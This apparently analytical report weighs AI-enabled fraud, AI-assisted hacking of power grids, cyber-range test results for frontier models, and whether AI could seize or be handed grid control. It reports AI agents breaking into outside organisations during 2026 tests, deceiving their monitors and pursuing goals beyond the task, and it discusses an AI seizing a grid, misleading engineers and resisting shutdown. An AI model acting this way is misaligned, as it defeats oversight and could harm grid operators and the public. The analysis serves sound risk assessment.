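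But AI can't only have replaced the tools criminals already used, because fraud has risen substantially on every measure above. The North Korean workers could hardly have kept their jobs without AI's help. Still, the fraud statistics have no comparison group like those in the biology trials. Nobody can observe the same year without AI, so the statistics can show that fraud and AI use grew together, but not how much of the growth AI caused.

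The British figures allow a rough test of Altman's warning. Losses to impersonation fell in 2025, when they should have been rising if fake voices and faces were defeating the banks. Criminals posing as police or bank staff took £55.5 million, and those posing as other trusted people or organisations took £36.9 million, both the lowest since comparable records began in 2020. Losses to criminals posing as company bosses fell to £5.6 million.

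Losses grew for scams that identity checks don't prevent. Victims lost a record £221.5 million to investment scams, and fake sales and romance scams also reached record levels. Combined losses from these three types and advance-fee scams, in which victims pay for a promised reward that never comes, rose 35% to £437 million. In these cases, the bank's real customer wants to make the payment. A warning about mismatched names won't stop a customer who has the recipient's correct name but believes a false promise. AI may well be making the promises more convincing, but this problem is different from the one Altman described.

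UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened. Some of the 2025 losses must therefore come from scams that began before the latest AI tools existed, which complicates the comparison a little.

### Banks and police have AI too

Banks already use software to look for unusual behaviour, even when someone logs in with the right password. Whether such defences can cope with much more crime depends partly on how much they miss now. In 2025, British banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal through unauthorised fraud. If attempts grew tenfold, the banks would have to stop 97p of every £1 to keep losses the same.

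Nothing like that has happened so far. UK Finance's figures imply that the value of attempted unauthorised fraud rose by about 6% in 2025, while the share that banks stopped rose from about 67% to 70%. Card fraud has fallen by about a third since 2016 as a share of card spending. There are many more cases now, but the average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025.

Attempts to trick customers are growing faster than confirmed fraud. BioCatch, one of the companies behind the foreword, saw scam attempts rise 62% in 2025 across nine British financial institutions. Confirmed cases of authorised fraud rose only 7%. BioCatch sells fraud detection, so it benefits from reporting a large increase, and the two figures don't cover the same banks. Still, if both are roughly right, most of the additional attempts failed.

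The police are in a weaker position. Europol describes a "velocity gap" between criminals who adopt new technology quickly and investigators who wait for data from other countries. It wants police forces to use more AI. But a specialist British police unit funded by the banks prevented £273 million of theft in 2025, up from £64.9 million in 2024. Most fraud still never reaches an investigator. People and organisations made about 349,000 fraud reports directly to the British national reporting service in the year to June 2026, less than a tenth of the number of frauds in the ONS survey.

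The "Wild West" has partly arrived, because the British authorities already can't deal with most fraud. The country has not broken down as a result, which suggests that overwhelmed police are not enough to cause a catastrophe. Banks have prevented or covered much of the loss by blocking payments and refunding customers. It would be more dangerous if that protection failed too.

Incentives matter here as much as technology. British banks have to refund many victims of authorised fraud, so they save money by preventing it. UK Finance, a lobby group that would like others to share the cost, complains that social networks and telephone companies, where most of these scams begin, have no such duty. The argument seems sound, because a platform that earns money from fraudulent advertisements has less reason to use good AI to find them.

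### Whether small losses add up

Many British fraud victims get their money back. The ONS found that victims were fully refunded in 2.1 million of the about 3 million frauds that involved a loss in the year to March 2025. The proportion is lower for authorised fraud. City AM reports that banks returned £354.3 million, or 61% of the losses, in 2025. The criminals still keep the money, and the bank's other customers presumably end up paying for the refunds.

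American victims have less protection of this kind. If they report a fraudulent transfer quickly, an FBI team asks banks to freeze the money. In 2025 the team got $679 million frozen, which was 58% of the amount at stake in the cases it took on but only about 3% of all losses reported to the centre.

Some victims also lose much more than the average, and the harm to them is serious and hard to reverse. In 2025, more than 12,000 Americans aged 60 or over each reported losing over $100,000. The FBI also contacted 3,780 people who were being targeted in ongoing cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed. It referred 38 of them to a specialist for suicide intervention.

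Whether criminal use of AI amounts to a catastrophe depends first on which losses we add together. No single fraud comes near the thresholds in the California and New York laws. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey used a threshold of $100 billion over five years. At the 2025 rate, American internet crime as a whole would just reach it, costing $104 billion over five years, of which the AI-related part would be about $4.5 billion.

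Using a worldwide total changes the answer. Nasdaq Verafin, the other company behind the foreword, estimates that consumers around the world lost £430 billion to fraud in 2025. If 4.3% of that were AI-related, as in the FBI's figures, five years of losses at that rate would come to about £92 billion, or more than $100 billion. This calculation is extremely rough because it applies an American label for AI-related fraud to an industry estimate, but it shows that such fraud could count as "catastrophic" on that scale without anyone recognising it as such.

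The "Wild West" argument is about institutions, which can cope with rising crime for years and then fail suddenly. A bank can refund 1% of its customers but not half of them. If people stopped believing that their savings were safe, they might withdraw them even if no criminal had targeted their own accounts. The British and American figures don't suggest that such a failure is close, but they can't rule it out, because they measure losses and not how much more the banks could absorb.

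Crime could also contribute to a catastrophe indirectly. In the British scenario, governments are so busy with the immediate crisis that they fail to agree on how to manage AI in the long term. There is some reason for hope, since fraud has also led countries to work together. In 2025, the FBI and Indian police carried out 13 joint operations against fraudulent call centres and made about 175 arrests.

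## Attacks on power grids by people using AI

A power grid can fail across a whole country in seconds, whereas losses from fraud build up over years. In Altman's example, a hostile state uses superior AI to take down the American grid. The attackers would have to reach the equipment that controls the flow of power, not just an electricity company's office computers, and cause a failure too large for the grid to absorb. To kill very large numbers of people, they would then have to keep the power off for weeks or months.

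### How a grid fails

Grids store little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly as much as people are using at every moment. European generators spin in step and produce current that alternates at 50 cycles a second. If a large power station stops, the others carry a heavier load and slow down, and the frequency falls. Operators keep spare capacity ready to replace the lost power. They also have to keep the voltage within limits.

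Equipment that runs far outside its limits can overheat or break, so automatic devices disconnect it first. This protects the equipment but puts more strain on whatever is still connected. In a made-up example, four identical lines bring a city 340 megawatts, 85 on each, and a line disconnects if it has to carry more than 120. If one line fails, the other three carry about 113 each and the city keeps its power. If a second line fails, the last two would have to carry 170 each, so they disconnect too and the city goes dark. Engineers call this chain reaction a cascade.

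Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of any single large component. If they lose more than that, automatic systems cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. A very wide blackout therefore usually requires several things to go wrong at once.

A chain of generator disconnections accidentally caused a blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that the voltage had risen too high. Generators disconnected to prevent damage, which pushed the voltage up further and made more of them disconnect. Spain lost about 15 gigawatts, roughly 60% of the power it was using, in about five seconds. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack.

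### Short and long outages

Portugal restored its grid by around midnight and Spain by about four the next morning, less than 16 hours after the failure. News reports linked several deaths to the blackout, including those of a Spanish family poisoned by generator fumes. In 2003, a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, most of them for less than two days. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. A short outage can kill people, but not on the scale of the doomsday scenarios.

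Those scenarios require a long blackout. Hospitals, water pumps and telephone masts have backup power, but many run short of fuel or battery charge within hours or days. Food spoils, and petrol stations can't pump the fuel that lorries need to bring more. In 2008 William Graham, who led a US commission on electromagnetic attack, told Congress that perhaps a tenth of Americans could survive the loss of the country's infrastructure. He was describing the effects of a nuclear explosion high above the country, not a cyberattack, and said that nobody had experience of such a loss.

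Puerto Rico offers better evidence. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of its grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited almost a year for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that all the effects of the storm caused 2,975 extra deaths in the first five months or so, which is only about one person in 1,100. But the island received fuel, generators and repair crews from outside, and a whole continent without power would have fewer places to get them from.

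How long an outage lasts depends on what still works. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers begin with the few that don't, or draw power from a neighbouring grid. Spain did both, using hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco. Engineers then reconnect one area at a time, keeping supply and demand in balance, which requires working communications and enough trained staff.

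Equipment that has only disconnected can be running again within hours, but a replacement for a broken large transformer often takes two years or more to arrive, because manufacturers build them to order. A cyberattack can cause physical damage. In a 2007 test, the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a generator using only computer commands. But no publicly known cyberattack has destroyed enough of a grid's heavy equipment to cause a long blackout.

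### The record so far

The first confirmed blackout from a cyberattack was in western Ukraine in December 2015. The hackers, whom Ukraine and the United States linked to Russia, cut power to customers of three regional electricity companies. A year later, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv. Both times, staff restored power by going to the substations and operating the equipment by hand.

| Event | Who lost power | For how long | Part played by AI |
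|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 (attack) | About 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | None known |
| Kyiv, December 2016 (attack) | Users of about a fifth of the city's electricity | A little over an hour | None known |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 (accident) | More than 50 million people | Up to about 16 hours | None known |
| Sweden, spring 2025 (failed attack) | Nobody | None | None known |
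| Poland, December 2025 (attack) | Nobody | None | Suspected in a linked attack on a manufacturer |
| Caracas, January 2026 (reported attack) | Much of the city | Minutes for most people | None known |
| Small British power plant, July 2026 (attack) | No customers reported | Plant offline for 4 days | None known |

The Iberian blackout, which was an accident, was by far the largest of these events. It caused roughly a hundred times as many person-hours without power as the 2015 attack in Ukraine, assuming that each Ukrainian customer represented two or three people who lost power for six hours and that the average person in Spain and Portugal lost it for eight.

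Most of the recent attacks failed or had little effect on supply. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes how pro-Russian hackers tried to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden. The more ambitious Polish attack hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, but it did not interrupt electricity or heat, according to CERT Polska, the country's national response team. The team suspected that a language model had written part of the destructive software that hit a manufacturing company on the same day, though people wrote such software long before language models existed.

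US officials told The New York Times that an American cyberattack cut the power in Caracas during the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces also used bombs that night, so it is difficult to know how much of the damage the cyberattack caused.

The British case is the clearest recent example of an attack that stopped a plant. Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (2026), which relies on a Telegraph report, calls it probably the first attack of its kind. *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) also cites the Telegraph for who was to blame, and *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) calls the hackers only "suspected" Iranians. Officials said the wider grid was never in danger, as we should expect of a system that can survive the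 sudden loss of a much larger plant.

Other attacks on electricity companies did most or all of their damage to things other than the power supply. In October 2026, an intrusion at a cooperative in Colorado disrupted its billing and telephones, according to DysruptionHub's *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado* (2026). A criminal group said it had stolen data and threatened more disruption. In December, Russian hackers replaced the home page of Kyiv's electricity distributor with propaganda. Residents were using the site to cope with long blackouts caused by Russian strikes on the energy system, according to Antoniuk's *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (2026). A state at war can do more lasting damage with missiles than its hackers have done so far.

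### What AI can do in hacking tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over without human help. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success, in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a small corporate network called "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take human professionals about 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It started with access to the network, which was weakly protected and had nobody defending it.

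A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can reliably complete, by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which would mean almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure their limits.

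AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range with the security firm SpecterOps. The range, called "Zero Energy", simulates the office network of a fictional commercial research firm, not a power company. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate way in, but according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this one had stronger security and no planted route. Two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed.

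| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had not expected the models to beat the range so quickly. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said it should have lasted until 2027. The models also did original security research during the attacks, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

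Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the models didn't refuse. No security team was watching. And, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, an error in the setup gave the model access it wasn't supposed to have. The small number of runs is less of a problem. Twelve successes out of twelve would still be fairly likely if the model's true failure rate were one in ten, but a model that failed that rarely would still be a threat to the network.

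AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That reasonably describes the models' skill, since they might do better with more time or better tools. But the findings don't establish a minimum chance of success against a real company, whose security team might have noticed the attack in the first hour.

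*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on problems that involve real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy problems and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any problems in the top category, "Elite".

### From an office network to a control room

Electricity companies have two kinds of computer system. Their information technology (IT) handles email, bills and staff records. Their operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment such as generators and switches. Companies usually put barriers of varying quality between the two. The Colorado intrusion shows how an attack can disrupt office work, and the British one shows that hackers sometimes stop a plant.

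Zero Energy tested only the first kind. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, describes the target as an enterprise network, which the attacker had to take over to succeed. An attacker who took over such a network at a real electricity company might have reached a barrier in front of the controls, or might have found no effective barrier there.

AISI has another range, "Cooling Tower", for the second kind. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT sections and didn't finish, so the result showed very little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. This is the most relevant test result for the grid, and the two Astras have since surpassed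 that model at breaking into companies.

Cooling Tower is a small network without active defenders, whereas a real grid contains thousands of sites, with equipment of different ages from different manufacturers. To cause a cascading failure, attackers would have to understand how power flows through that particular grid and how its automatic protection responds. They would also have to cause enough disruption at once to exceed the margin that operators keep for accidents. Even then, engineers could drive to substations and reconnect them by hand, as they did in Ukraine.

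AI could help with some of this, because it can read technical manuals quickly and work on many targets at once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs like those in the AISI test. Attackers who need to affect many sites together would benefit more from this than attackers with a single target. No published test has measured whether a model can plan the physical part of a wide blackout, so whether one can is unknown.

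A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, suggests that the physical part of an attack may become more important. In its view, if attackers and defenders both have AI that is good at finding flaws, the advantage will go to people with skills that AI lacks, such as combining hacking with physical effects. This would favour states, which already have specialists. Russia blacked out parts of Ukraine a decade ago without AI. AI would help states less than it would help a smaller group that has the motive but has never had the staff. Criminals who hack for profit usually have less reason than a hostile state to want a long blackout.

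### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

An attacker can exploit any software flaw that AI finds, and a defender can fix it. Boaz Barak argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that defenders will gain more in the end. Software is insecure today partly because companies earn more from new features than from fixing old mistakes, and the harm from a mistake often falls on someone else. If AI makes programming almost free, companies can both add features and fix mistakes. Eventually, AI might make it practical to prove mathematically that widely used programs are free of certain errors.

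Barak also expects AI to do the tedious work that small organisations neglect, such as installing updates and watching the network at night. Hospitals and city halls often can't afford a security team, and surely many small electricity companies can't either. He accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner and gain an advantage in the short run. People can also trick AI defenders into ignoring their instructions.

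In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), takes the opposite view. He argues that attackers can automate more easily than defenders because only attackers know at once whether an attempt has worked. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to approve each defensive step, which slows defence.

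This objection seems especially strong for power grids. An office can usually manage without email for an hour while someone reverses a bad update, but a control room has a much smaller margin for error, and its equipment may be decades old and hard to take out of service. But Chismon's argument is about what defenders can safely automate now, and Barak's is mostly about the long term, so both may be right.

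In at least one large project, the number of known flaws has grown faster than the number of fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the others may have been fixed without a record, and many reports were presumably recent, but volunteers maintain a lot of widely used software and can't suddenly work twenty times as fast.

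Large companies can do better. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any full year before 2026. Microsoft attributed the volume to language models. But a fix protects customers only after they install it, and Barak hopes AI will take over that work.

Across the software industry, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice as many as in all of 2025, according to the technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers continued to exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, or about 1,400 in 2026. The same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700. Defenders therefore had about twice as many dangerous flaws to deal with, and had to find them among twice as many that nobody exploited. However, most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and defenders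 can't fix a flaw until someone finds it.

In September, Martin noted that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Geo News lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department among the recent victims of AI-assisted attacks.

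The NCSC's account of these attacks gives some support to each side. AI made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the incidents. The AI agents were also noisy and therefore easy to detect. This matters for the AISI results because the models in those tests weren't penalised for being noticed. The NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

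NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 announcement, warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. An attack on infrastructure need not cause a blackout, as the Colorado case shows. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from NCSC's annual review, predicted that AI would increase hostile groups' speed and scale but probably wouldn't change their goals. If that is right, the states that already probe power systems will do so more often, and most other groups will keep seeking money or secrets.

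Defenders also have limited time while only a few companies control the best models. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking skill, and its later tests found a smaller gap. If open-weight models take no more than ten months to match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, anyone will be able to download a model that good by September 2027, and its maker won't be able to enforce any safeguards. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps.

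AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, recommends using AI to strengthen systems before an attack, to detect and investigate intrusions, and to automate some of the response. Chismon would start with low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts, and doesn't think anyone should rely on automated defence yet. Meanwhile, electricity companies can take steps that don't depend on AI, such as separating their controls from their office networks, keeping spare transformers, and practising restarting the grid by hand. The last two would also shorten blackouts caused by storms or accidents.

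## AI systems in control of power grids

An AI system could gain control of a power grid without anyone planning an attack. People who talk about AI "taking over the grid" tend to conflate two ways this might happen. One is seizure, in which a system that has escaped its operators breaks into the equipment that controls the grid and keeps hold of it. The other is delegation, in which electricity companies hand AI one decision after another until their staff can no longer understand the decisions or take them back. Each step of delegation may look like good management at the time.

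The fear that machines will seize control goes back to the first computers. In ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the Associated Press notes that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people. Sam Altman found it hardest to picture the danger of people handing control to AI, which the UK government's 2023 paper on frontier AI calls "overreliance". Better security might prevent AI from seizing control, but it would do little to stop a company from giving control away.

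### What a seizure would require

According to the UK government's paper, an AI system that threatened humanity's existence would need some control over systems with major effects, such as weapons or finance. People might give it that control, or it might gain it by itself. It would also have to be able to manipulate those systems and defeat the measures people took against it. Seizing a power grid would be a much smaller disaster than human extinction, but an AI that didn't meet all these conditions could hardly hold a grid for long.

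Few electricity companies seem to have given AI direct control of important equipment, so a rogue system would probably have to break in. AI systems have done well enough in hacking tests to worry the owner of a poorly protected power plant, but they have not come close to showing that they could take control of a national grid.

There is less evidence about whether an AI system could manipulate a grid once it got in. Causing a blackout takes less skill than running a captured grid, which would mean balancing supply and demand while engineers tried to take back control. A blackout might also harm the system that caused it, because AI runs in data centres that need a great deal of electricity. Backup generators would keep some running until the fuel ran out. A blackout would do less harm to a system with copies in several countries, but that system would have more computers to control. No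 published test has measured any of this.

Engineers can counter a seizure in ways that software can't easily block, such as cutting a substation's outside connections and working the switches by hand. An AI system might still mislead them about what was happening, or persuade somebody to help it. Some of the experts who contributed to the UK government's paper thought future models would probably be good at manipulating people into carrying out physical tasks. They disagreed about whether anyone could design a reliable way to shut such models down.

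The paper also lists abilities that would make a system harder to stop, such as copying itself to other computers, cooperating with other AI systems, improving itself, or recognising when it is being tested and behaving differently in real use. Experts disagreed about whether these abilities could emerge unplanned or only if people designed them. This matters because a government can more easily ban people from designing such abilities than prevent them from emerging by accident.

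### Evidence since February 2026

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report concluded that the AI systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios reported this conclusion and said AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down.

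The main evidence since then is the break-ins by AI agents during company tests in the summer of 2026. Anthropic alone disclosed incidents involving three models and three outside organisations, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. Because testers had removed some safeguards, the incidents are weak evidence of how often a fully protected model would do the same.

The February judgement is therefore most out of date on access to real-world systems. The incidents also showed some ability to plan and hide. They did not show that an AI system could keep control of anything while its operators were trying to stop it, which a seizure would require. The report's conclusion probably still holds, but with a smaller margin than in February.

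Analysts who spoke to ABC News in September drew different conclusions from the incidents. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology thought people were right to sense danger. In Jackson's view, the incidents showed how hard it is to make AI respect its overseers' goals, since the agents tried to deceive the people monitoring them and pursued an intermediate goal outside the test. "We don't know what kind of goals" a model will eventually develop, Jackson said. On this argument, even an AI that doesn't seek power could break into a control system if that seemed a useful step towards finishing an ordinary task.

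Peter Slattery of MIT was unsure how urgent the danger is, and Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University had not yet seen "a compelling argument of how it could materially happen". Das pointed out that AI companies want more chips and data centres than they can get. Because computing power and good data are both scarce, he saw no plausible way for a model to improve itself until it escaped human control. He found it more plausible that a malicious person would use AI to make a weapon.

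Das's argument about scarcity is strongest against a sudden leap to superhuman AI and weaker against a grid attack, which might need only a badly supervised model that is very good at hacking. Models have kept improving at hacking despite the shortage, as the British test results for GPT-6.2 Astra show. But Das is right that public warnings of a grid takeover lack detail. People who give them usually describe the break-in and the disaster, but not how the system would run the grid or keep the engineers away.

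### What AI does on the grid today

Delegation is easier to study, because grid operators and their regulators publish some of what they do. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid, which has about 1,250 generating units and serves more than 27 million customers. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two ways ERCOT was using machine learning. One tool forecasts how much charge is left in batteries and how much power large, flexible customers will use. The other looks for unusual jumps in market prices.

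Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT has since begun working with MIT on planning new connections. Before a power station or data centre joins a grid, engineers must check whether it could overload the lines or disturb the voltage. Machine learning might shorten the queue for these studies, which has grown partly because of demand from AI companies. A mistake in a study could be serious, but engineers have time to find it before anyone switches on the new connection.

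Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that other electricity companies use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Companies in New York also use it for inspections, modelling power cuts and customer service, according to King (2026) in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. A poor forecast can cause harm even if the AI does not operate any equipment. If operators expect a mild evening and too few power stations are ready when demand jumps, they may have to cut customers off.

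AI is also entering the control room. EPRI (2026), the American electricity industry's research institute, has presented a tool that lets staff ask questions in ordinary language about alarms and live operating data. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi) describes a similar alarm tool at a US national laboratory that assists operators and takes over repetitive tasks. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

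Some AI does sit closer to the equipment. The main official advice on this is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other agencies. Together they represent seven countries. They describe established and possible uses at each level of an industrial system:

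| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Sensors and moving parts | Their data trains models and reveals unusual behaviour |
| Local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | Small trained models spot faults, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| Local supervision | Screens and software for one process | Models warn staff of early signs of equipment trouble |
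| Site-wide supervision | Monitoring and records for a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
| Business networks | Office computers | Language models and agents improve office work and analyse exported data |

The local controllers are the clearest case of direct control by AI, but their models are small and do narrow jobs. Language models are usually used in the office instead. ERCOT, EPRI and Choi all describe tools that inform an operator. Decisions to switch a major line, cut off a district or restart the grid are still made by people, or by older automation that follows rules engineers wrote.

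People handed many grid decisions to automated systems long ago. Protective devices disconnect a failing line far faster than anyone could react, and conventional software recalculates every few minutes how much each Texas power station should produce. Engineers can read the rules these systems follow and predict what they will do, which is much harder with a large trained model. Losing that ability is more worrying than no longer making each decision by hand.

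In 2025 ERCOT was cautious about language models, saying that they were trained on little specialised data about power systems, don't adapt well to the laws of physics and give answers based on probability, which makes them unreliable for critical work. But it also hoped that automation with AI would reduce manual errors and improve real-time control. The trade publication Utility Dive has reported a concern that such systems could bypass human decisions and cause the failures they are meant to prevent. It has also reported an expectation that rapid adoption could make "what is impossible today standard operating practice in a few years".

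### What the official advice asks of operators

The CISA guidance advises companies to limit AI's active control of industrial equipment unless a person is involved. It says language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because they can invent plausible but false information. It also urges caution about any AI that acts directly, since a problem can grow before the operators know about it. The guidance states, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and equipment.

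Keeping a person involved only helps if that person can tell when the AI is wrong. The agencies therefore advise companies to train staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading or the sound of a machine. They also ask companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. As an invented example, suppose a model makes 10,000 checks, and 10 of them involve real faults. If it catches 99% of the faults and raises false alarms on 1% of the other checks, it will produce about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones. With only one alarm in eleven being real, tired operators may start to ignore them all.

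Staff who rely on a model that is nearly always right may lose the skills they need to run equipment without it, or miss a danger because the AI missed it. Companies should keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual operation, and decide beforehand how badly the AI has to perform before they switch. They should also insist that suppliers let them turn AI features off, because some industrial devices now come with AI built in.

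The agencies prefer a company to send data out of its control network for an AI system to analyse, so that the AI has no lasting connection back in. This recommendation also helps against seizure, because a model that receives data through a one-way link can give bad advice but can't operate a switch, even if someone has taken it over.

This guidance is voluntary, and practice seems to lag behind it. It recommends that companies log what an AI system received and produced, under an identity separate from any human user's. One expert told Wilden that most electricity companies "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". If so, they would struggle to find the cause of an AI mistake, and so to know whether the system was safe to turn back on. Wilden also found that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use, which suggests that many companies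 are being careful.

In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission decided to require electricity companies and other utilities to report on their AI use twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026) reports that the regulators saw a risk to critical infrastructure in a "growing dependency" on these systems. The requirement doesn't limit what a company may delegate to AI, but over several years the reports could show whether AI is moving from forecasting towards control.

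### A warning from 2003

The North American blackout of August 14, 2003 shows how software can help cause a grid failure without controlling any equipment. Shortly after 2 p.m., the alarm system failed at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, and nobody in the control room noticed. Over the next hour and a half, three major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected without setting off an alarm. The operators discounted phone calls reporting problems because their screens looked normal. Soon after 4 p.m., the failures spread out of control.

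An American and Canadian task force later concluded that the operators could probably have prevented the wider blackout by cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time. They had the authority to do so but did not know they needed to. Software was only part of the cause, since FirstEnergy had also let the trees grow too tall.

No AI was involved that afternoon, and people made every important decision, so by the usual test humans were fully in the loop. But they relied on one alarm system to follow what was happening, and had no routine check that would have shown them it had stopped working. A language model that summarises alarms could fail in a similar way, or in a worse one, because it might produce a reassuring summary instead of showing nothing. The usual promise that AI will only advise the operators is therefore less comforting than it sounds.

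### How delegation could become hard to reverse

The UK government's paper describes overreliance as ending in dependence that people can't undo. FirstEnergy's dependence on its alarm system was reversible, because engineers could repair the system and go back to work. Getting from today's forecasting tools to irreversible dependence would take several more steps, but reasonable people could take each of them.

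If the AI's recommendations became better than the operators' own, an operator who overruled it would usually be wrong, and managers would notice. Operators would learn to approve whatever it recommended. The company would hire fewer experienced people, since approving recommendations takes little experience, and after some years hardly anyone would remember how to run the grid without the AI. Altman's chess example is similar, in that the human partner eventually makes the machine's play worse.

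The grid itself may also come to depend on AI. An operator who trusts AI to balance thousands of batteries, wind farms and data centres can run the system closer to its limits, which saves money. But a grid that relies on constant fine adjustment may be impossible for even skilled staff to run by hand. The company could then switch the AI off only by accepting blackouts, so the AI could stay in control without resisting shutdown.

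Shared suppliers would add a further danger, which the UK government's paper calls a "single point of failure". In this pathway, one AI company gets so far ahead that its model controls many key systems or forms the basis of the models that do. Suppose ten grid companies each use AI that fails badly on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more of the companies will have a failure on the same day about once in 60 years. If all ten use the same model and every failure comes from a shared fault, all ten will have a failure on the same day about once every three years. A shared fault could disable far more than the single large component whose loss grid operators plan for.

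AI may take control of power grids more slowly than it does most industries, because electricity companies replace equipment slowly, regulators watch them closely, and a mistake is visible to millions of people at once. The strongest pressure towards faster adoption is probably commercial. In its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science expects commercial and security motives to drive rapid adoption of AI in most futures, and in one scenario, "Transformation Economy", people end up "out of the loop" for most tasks.

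Grid operators could find out how dependent they have become on AI by deliberately turning it off. A control room might run for a few hours on a quiet day with only its older tools, and compare the results with a normal shift. This would show whether the company still has a choice about using AI, at a time when it can turn the system back on if the staff struggle.

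## AI that disappoints and becomes irrelevant

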